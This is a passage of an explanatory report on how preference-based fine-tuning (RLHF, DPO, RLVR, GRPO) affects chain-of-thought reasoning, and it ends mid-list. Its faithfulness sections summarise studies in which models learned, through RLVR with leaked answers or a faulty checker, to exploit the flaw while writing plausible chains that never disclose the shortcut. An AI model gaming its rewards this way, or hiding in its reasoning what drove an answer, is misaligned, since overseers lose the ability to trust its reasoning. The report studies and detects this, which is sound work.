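# How preference-based fine-tuning shapes multi-step reasoning in language models

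## What are reasoning chains and preference-based fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Given a problem, it can write intermediate steps before it states an answer. These steps are its reasoning chain, which many papers call a chain of thought. Preference-based fine-tuning is a later round of training that makes preferred outputs more likely and dispreferred outputs less likely. Because the reasoning chain is part of the output, training that favours an answer also favours the text that led up to it.

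### From next-token prediction to chains

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

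Here $\pi$ is the model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. So each step of a chain becomes input to the next.

The program usually samples the next token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, one prompt can yield many different chains, some right and some wrong, and most of the training methods below need that variety.

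*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example. The model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the prompt included a similar question with only its final answer. When the sample answer also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

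The idea is slightly older than that experiment. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while larger models with one did steadily better than smaller ones. The researchers also gave a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) four worked examples and no extra training. It evaluated polynomials with 20.1% accuracy, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought because a scratchpad explicitly stores values for later reuse. The difference is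 small, since in both cases later tokens can draw on everything written so far.

Wei and colleagues showed that worked examples alone could improve a large model's reasoning. With eight in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Small models got worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and models of that size produced fluent but illogical chains. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to trigger a chain without any examples.

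Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so these models could already write useful chains. It is harder to tell from some of the results whether human feedback contributed to that ability. Wei and colleagues presumed that OpenAI had already used human feedback to tune the GPT-3 versions they tested. The scratchpad result on polynomials is easier to interpret, because that model had only been pretrained.

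Developers then began training models directly to produce long chains. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in January 2025 were the first prominent "reasoning models". They write out their working separately before the reply, sometimes at a length of thousands of tokens. In his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert describes a variant called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, with no worked examples to imitate first. He also lists OpenThinker3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons well after imitating chains from a larger one. The size threshold of 2022 therefore applied to prompting, not to models trained to reason. By the end of 2025 the label "reasoning model" was fading, as DeepSeek's V3.2 integrated thinking into ordinary tool use.

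### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a large part of the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

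Next, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning. If the examples contain reasoning chains, the model learns to write chains in that style.

In the last stage, the model produces its own outputs and receives feedback on them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. It used roughly 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of this training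 had little to do with reasoning. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the prompts, and mathematics was not among the categories the team listed.

Recipes have since grown longer and more varied. *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully open recipe, went from imitation to preference pairs to a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. R1 used imitation, then reinforcement learning, then more imitation on about 800,000 filtered samples, and then a final mixed round. Several laboratories in 2026 train specialist models for separate domains and then distil them into one. These differences affect how to interpret any result about feedback, because the starting model (the model before the feedback in question) may be a raw base model in one experiment and a heavily tuned one in the next.

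### Turning comparisons into a training signal

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one or to give a consistent mark out of ten. A comparison is not yet a number that training can maximise, though, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a judge preferring output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ is

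$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The assumption is a strong one. No set of scores can represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

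A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the collected comparisons, where $y_w$ is the output the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. The penalty is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser and large when it has them the wrong way round.

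Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The first term is its average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and outputs $y$ that the model samples. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the outputs of $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$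 sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could produce outputs unlike any the reward model learned from, where the scores are unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

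$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned model $\pi^*$ is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, and the starting model gives the worse one (reward 0) a probability of 0.9 and the better one (reward 1) a probability of 0.1. With $\beta=0.5$, the better output's probability rises to 0.45, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises above 0.999. An output with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so the formula on its own rules out very few outputs.

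Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they did not need it. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))+\beta\log Z(x)$, and since the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on a difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). It rests on one quantity, the shift in an output's log-probability since training began:

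$$s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For one compared pair, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset of pairs. The other symbols keep their meanings. The first shift measures how much more likely the preferred output has become, and the second does the same for the rejected output. At the outset both shifts equal 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between them widens. DPO needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form it samples nothing during training, working instead through a fixed set of pairs.

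DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so training can reduce the loss even as the preferred output becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that this happens in practice and that its effects are poorly understood. The original DPO experiments covered only sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about multi-step reasoning. Both DPO and the usual form of RLHF judge the output as a whole, which leaves open how that judgement affects individual steps.

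### Replacing the judge with a check

Some problems have answers that a program can check, so people don't need to judge which answer is better. For these problems, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, replaces the reward model with such a program. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes its chain and puts the result in a marked box. The program reads the box and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs, such as the tenth Fibonacci number, which is 55.

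An answer check is much harder to exploit than a reward model, and Lambert notes that many RLVR runs on mathematics therefore set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the drift penalty. Long training runs on agent tasks have begun to use the penalty again for stability. But an answer check evaluates only the final answer. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. An answer check would have given both full reward.

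"Preference-based" is used in two senses. In the narrow sense, the preferences are human judgements, whether people's rankings train the model directly or through a reward model. In the wide sense, any ranking of outputs counts, including one where a program has ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Lambert's textbook uses both senses: an early passage lists preference fine-tuning and RLVR as separate stages, and a later one includes learning from code and mathematics results in a broader field of preference fine-tuning. DPO works equally well on pairs ranked by a person or by an answer check, so the choice of algorithm does not determine which sense applies. From here on, this report uses "human preferences" for the narrow sense and treats results from answer checks separately. A person may prefer a confident, well-laid-out answer that is wrong, so evidence about one kind of ranking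 does not carry over to the other.

### Measuring success over several attempts

Because sampling is random, the share of problems a model solves depends on how many tries it gets. Pass@1 is accuracy with one sample per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a probability of $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%, of solving it at least once in 64 tries.

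The gap can be large on real tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They also showed that plugging an observed success rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate. Their remedy is to draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

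$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem before averaging. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With one success in ten samples and $k=5$, this gives 0.5, where the plug-in formula gives 0.41.

Temperature affects the comparison too. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when there are many tries. A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who cannot tell which of the $k$ answers is right.

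Very different models can also have the same average. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 5% on 100 problems. If the first has a 5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@64 is about 96%, but if the second always solves the same five problems and never solves the other 95, its pass@64 is still 5%.

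## Why does writing out steps help, and does the model follow what it writes?

Everything in a reasoning chain comes from the prompt and the model's weights, so it isn't obvious why writing it out should improve the answer. The two main explanations, which can both be true, are that written steps let a network carry out more operations in sequence than it could in a single pass, and that they connect facts that rarely appeared together in the training text. Whether the chain also accurately records how the model reached its answer is a separate question that requires different experiments.

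### Serial computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers at every token position, using only the layer below's output at that position and earlier ones. Information never moves back down the stack, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform one after another when producing a token, however long the prompt is.

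Writing a token gets around the limit because the program feeds the token back in at the bottom of the stack. A result that needed every layer to compute becomes an input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The token's content matters because nothing else is fed back to the bottom. Wei and colleagues had a model write as many dots as the tokens it would have needed to solve the problem. This gave it extra passes but carried no result from one pass to the next, and the model did no better than when it answered directly.

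Keeping track of swaps is a standard example. Five people start in rooms 1 to 5, and pairs of them trade places:

| Swap | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Dee | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ana and Eli | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

One of the chain formats in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) records the full state after each swap, as this table does. Each line depends only on the line above and one new swap, so each step is easy. But the order of the swaps matters. If the first two happened in the opposite order, Ana would be in room 4 after them, not room 2.

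A model that has to answer at once must combine the whole list within its layers. Instead of going one swap at a time, it could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. There are shortcuts that avoid this problem with four people, but researchers believe there are none with five. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), the same task is at the core of following chess moves, evaluating Python code and keeping track of entities in a text.

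The formal results use two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length, but each gate may take only two inputs. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, while the five-person puzzle is among the hardest in NC¹.

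*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. Both tasks used whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can answer every instance of either task directly. If the transformer writes out its steps in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, and the width need not grow with the problem.

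How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the swaps |
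| Polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

They could not name a reasoning problem where a chain of logarithmic length would help. Their positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism for drawing on earlier positions) and a slightly modified normalisation step. All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, not what training will produce.

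Experiments partly close that gap. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five items. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near the 20% expected from guessing one of five, but with a chain even shallow models solved the task. A chain also gives the model more to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which the model had to predict the same intermediate results but never received them back as input. It still could not do the task well, which is good evidence that the gain comes from feeding results back in. However, a model that learns the steps may not be able to extend them to much longer problems. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports that Feng and colleagues' arithmetic models generalized only from 15 operands to 18.

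Current models show the same pattern. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 two rearrangements in a row. The model found the final state in 96 of 100 cases when it wrote intermediate steps, but in only 3 of 100 without visible reasoning, where it usually repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the final state. Two rearrangements are far below the theoretical limit, so the theorems can't explain this failure, as Lee cautions. A network of this depth could in principle do the task in one pass, but the model had evidently not learned to.

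Lee also tested lists of 1,000 room swaps, with five documents per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning alone, with Sonnet typically writing about 28,000 tokens. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B solved none. When Lee asked models only to list the swaps and had a small program apply them, seven models, including Qwen3.5-397B, got every document right. They could read each event but had difficulty combining them.

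The serial-depth explanation also predicts that chains of thought should not help on tasks that don't need serial computation. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that only inherently serial benchmarks gained from them, but its classification of the benchmarks is open to doubt. It treats parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) as impossible for any transformer, based on a proof about restricted kinds of attention, whereas Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to learn it.

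### Joining facts learned apart

Writing out steps helps with many questions that need very little computation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model trained on such text may answer more accurately if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

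In terms of probability, suppose the model has often seen $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. If $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

and both factors on the right are things the model has had a chance to learn. Say that $B$ is true in 90% of cases where $A$ is, and that $C$ is true in 90% of cases with $B$ and 20% without it. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A model that has never seen $A$ and $C$ together tends to fall back on how common $C$ is overall, which might be 0.5. Sampling a value for $B$ first, and averaging over several samples, gets it close to 0.83.

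Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a line, then tested it in more complex artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables linked at random. They trained a small transformer on a million samples, each showing only a cluster of closely linked variables, and kept 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together. They then asked the model for the probability of one member of a pair given the other. The model did much better when it could first generate other variables of its own choosing. It did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal intermediate variables, while irrelevant variables gave no such benefit.

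The advantage of writing out steps depended on the training data. It almost vanished when samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When samples showed clusters of variables that had little to do with each other, the model learned no reliable links to chain together. For pairs of variables that the model had seen together, direct answers were already almost perfect. A model that saw everything and answered directly needed over three times as much training data to match one that saw only clusters and reasoned in steps. These are tiny worlds with no grammar or abstract concepts, so we can't infer the size of the effect in real models from them. The result still explains why writing out steps can help with a question that involves hardly any calculation.

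### Which sentences matter

Under either explanation, some written steps should affect the answer, but a modern chain can run to thousands of tokens, and much of it may have no effect. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured the effect of individual sentences in chains from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. It used one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

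Their main test resamples the chain. For a given sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the second set replaced the sentence with something else. They discarded replacements that meant roughly the same thing. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that turned back from an earlier approach, scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences.

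An older test, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest instead. The two results are compatible, because a calculation may supply the number the answer needs and yet be almost certain to appear once the model has chosen a plan.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell over several sentences. At sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and most continuations from there reached the correct answer, 19. The first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and the leading zero doesn't count. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would not reveal this improvement, because the model had not yet started the conversion.

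Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The measured effects of one sentence on another correlated only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which may explain some of the mismatch. Resampling avoids that problem but can miss a sentence's importance when another sentence would have served the same purpose. The researchers also applied their methods to other reasoning models, but the main results come from one model and ten mathematics problems of medium difficulty, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold everywhere.

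### Does the chain reflect the computation?

A sentence in the chain can influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't read that computation directly, so they change something and check whether the answer and the chain respond as they would if the chain were faithful.

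In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, for example by ordering the options so that the right answer in every worked example was (A). The cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought often did not mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or corrupted them, and the final answer did not always change. Viteri, Chatain and colleagues conclude from such results, in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024), that ordinary chains are not "load-bearing".

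The planted-cue test is most conclusive when it finds a fault. If adding a cue changes the answer and the chain never mentions the cue, the chain has left out a cause. But passing the test shows only that the model reported this cue, not that it reported everything else that influenced the answer. Cutting or corrupting the chain tests whether the answer depends on the text. A model may solve an easy problem before writing any steps and then write a sound explanation, in which case cutting the chain would not change the answer. An unchanged answer after a planted error is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the chain or corrected the error without saying so.

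More recent work follows the answer as it forms. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for chains in which the model had settled on an answer near the start and spent the rest of the text justifying it. They created three situations that invite this in mathematics problems:

- The prompt opened with the claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was such-and-such, and the claim was right.
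- The correct answer appeared as the question's number, and the model went through RLVR on questions with this leak.
- The model went through RLVR with a faulty check that also accepted any multiple of 5.

A chain counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the fault. After each step, the researchers prompted the model for an answer and measured how concentrated its probabilities were. Confidence tended to be high early in shortcut chains and to build gradually in the others.

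For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, early confidence separated the two kinds of chain with a score of 0.78 for the professor's hint and 0.87 for the leaked question number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having GPT-4o read the text worked less well. On the leaked numbers, it scored 0.62 on a measure that combines missed shortcuts and false alarms, compared with 0.90 for the confidence method. The confidence signal was weaker on code problems, falling to 0.64 with the professor's hint.

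Early confidence is a warning sign but not proof, because a model can also be sure early when the problem is easy. The labels are also slightly noisy, since a model that samples its chains may fail without the hint by chance. Ordinary chains often settle before the end, too. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of resampled continuations gave the same answer, and some of the reasoning after such a point serves no purpose. Settling early matters when it happens before the chain has given the model any grounds for its answer.

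### Feedback and faithfulness

In Zhang and colleagues' second and third situations, training rewarded the model for using a flaw, and the model learned to do so while still writing plausible chains. The model trained on leaked question numbers received high rewards, but failed when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading. Because an answer check scores only the final answer, a model gets the same reward whether or not its chain discloses a shortcut.

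Reward models read the chain, but a well-written rationalisation can look just like real reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues added their confidence signal to a reward model's score, its preference for faithful answers improved by about 8%. They also describe other projects that train models to acknowledge hints in the chain. Feedback can therefore make chains more or less faithful, depending on what it rewards. The experiment with planted flaws shows that RLVR can make chains less faithful when the data or the check is faulty. It does not show how a sound check affects faithfulness, and it did not train on human preferences.

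Viteri and colleagues tried to build the dependence in. Their method hides the question from the step that produces the answer. One copy of the model reads the question and writes a chain, and a second, frozen copy sees only the chain and has to predict the answer. The reward is

$$R=\ln \pi(\text{answer}\mid \text{chain})-\ln \pi(\text{answer}\mid \text{chain}')$$

where $\pi$ is the frozen copy and chain′ is what the untrained model writes for the same question. If the trained chain raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. They call the result "Markovian" because, as in a Markov process, what comes next depends only on the current state, which here is the chain.

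On sums of fifteen numbers, Mistral 7B originally listed the numbers and stated a total. After training, it kept a running total, adding one number at a time. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 69.1% in the best of three runs and to 58.2% in the worst. Reinforcement learning often raises accuracy on such problems anyway, so altering the chains gives better evidence of whether the model follows them. When the task was to predict Wikipedia text, deleting or replacing characters in the chains hurt predictions more after training than before. Other models could also use the trained chains to predict the answers, so the chains are unlikely to be in a code that only the trained model can read.

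Training raised next-token accuracy on open-ended text from Wikipedia from 8.2% to 10.5%, but the original model reaches about 16.9% in normal use. The method also has a loophole, because the first copy could work out the answer internally and write it down. Viteri and colleagues found that this did not happen in their mathematics tasks, where the answer was too hard to predict without steps. It might happen on easier problems or with a stronger model. They aim for a chain that is sufficient to produce the answer, and accept that it may not show how the first copy decided what to write.

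## How does a judgement on a whole answer change the steps inside it?

An answer check or a reward model gives one score to a whole output, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens deserve the credit or blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that reasoning chains run from about 500 tokens on school-level word problems to an average of about 23,000 when DeepSeek's R1 attempts a 2025 mathematics competition. The most common methods apply the whole score to every token and rely on repetition to separate the useful tokens from the rest.

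### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which for one prompt is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Nobody can sum over every possible output, but since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the slope of $J$ is itself an average over outputs that the model samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

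This is the policy gradient. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely at that point. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training pushes up the probability of every token in a correct answer with equal weight, whether or not that token helped.

Training separates useful tokens from irrelevant ones by averaging over many samples. Suppose a model checks its result half the time, which raises its chance of success from 20% to 60%. It also writes "Let's see" half the time, which makes no difference. In any single correct answer that contains both, training reinforces the phrase as much as the check. But out of 100 samples, about 40 are correct, and 30 of those contain the check while only 20 contain the phrase. Making one option more likely at a given point makes the alternatives less likely,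 so the 30 correct answers with the check outweigh the 10 without it, and the model learns to check more often. The 20 correct answers with the phrase and the 20 without it cancel out.

The update is less noisy if it uses the reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, such as the average reward for that prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this version for a whole output as $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi$. It pushes down the probability of answers that score below the baseline. Lambert explains that the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the model's probabilities sum to one, so a constant push on everything it samples cancels out on average.

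Ideally, each token would get credit for how much it changed the chance of success, which is the standard that *OPPO* (2026) uses. Here is an invented example of a chain that ends in a correct answer:

| What the model writes | Chance of success afterwards | Ideal credit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.25 | |
| Chooses a good plan | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| Restates the question | 0.70 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.30 | −0.40 |
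| Checks and corrects the slip | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Finishes the calculation | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.25, the simple method gives every token the full 0.75, including the tokens in the slip. The updates are still correct on average over many samples, because chains that contain the slip fail more often. However, the updates are noisy at every position, including positions that had no effect on the result.

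RLHF has traditionally used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. PPO can use these predictions to give tokens different amounts of credit, although Zhang notes that researchers dispute how good the predictions are.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores each against the others:

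$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's "advantage", and every token in the answer receives it. In a group of eight answers, two of them correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

To see what happens to a particular kind of step, add up the advantages of the answers that contain it:

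| Step | Correct answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | +1.73 |
| An unsound shortcut | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.58 |
| A stock phrase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 |

GRPO reinforces the check because it appears in a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, even though more wrong answers contain it in total. GRPO suppresses the shortcut, even though one correct answer contains it.

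Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. If $n$ of the $G$ answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. For a feature that appears in $k^+$ correct answers and $k^-$ wrong ones, the net push is

$$k^+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}-k^-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}=\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

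The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both correct and wrong answers, so the sign depends only on the bracket. GRPO therefore reinforces a feature if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the group provides no signal because there is nothing to compare.

The same reasoning applies to scores other than 0 and 1. For any reward, the net push equals $G$ times the covariance between the feature and the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation. Training with a reward model fitted to human comparisons therefore strengthens features that tend to accompany high scores, which may differ from those that accompany correct answers.

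A single group of answers gives only weak evidence about any feature. Suppose a useless phrase appears at random in half of all answers. In a group of eight answers with two correct, training will still have a net effect on the phrase 84% of the time, and is as likely to push it up as down. These errors cancel out only over many groups.

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the division multiplies the differences from the mean by 3.0 if one answer is correct, but by only 2.0 if four are. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Lambert points out that this also reduces the weight of hard problems with a single success, which may be the most valuable ones to learn from. The division doesn't change the sign of any difference,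 but it affects how much each group counts relative to the others.

### What the rule leaves out

The derivation treats each answer as a single unit that either has the feature or lacks it. Abdulsalam and colleagues present it as an argument about direction, not as a model of the whole training process, and it omits several things:

- **Token weights.** Some versions of GRPO divide each answer's total by its length, so a step counts for less in a long answer than in a short one.
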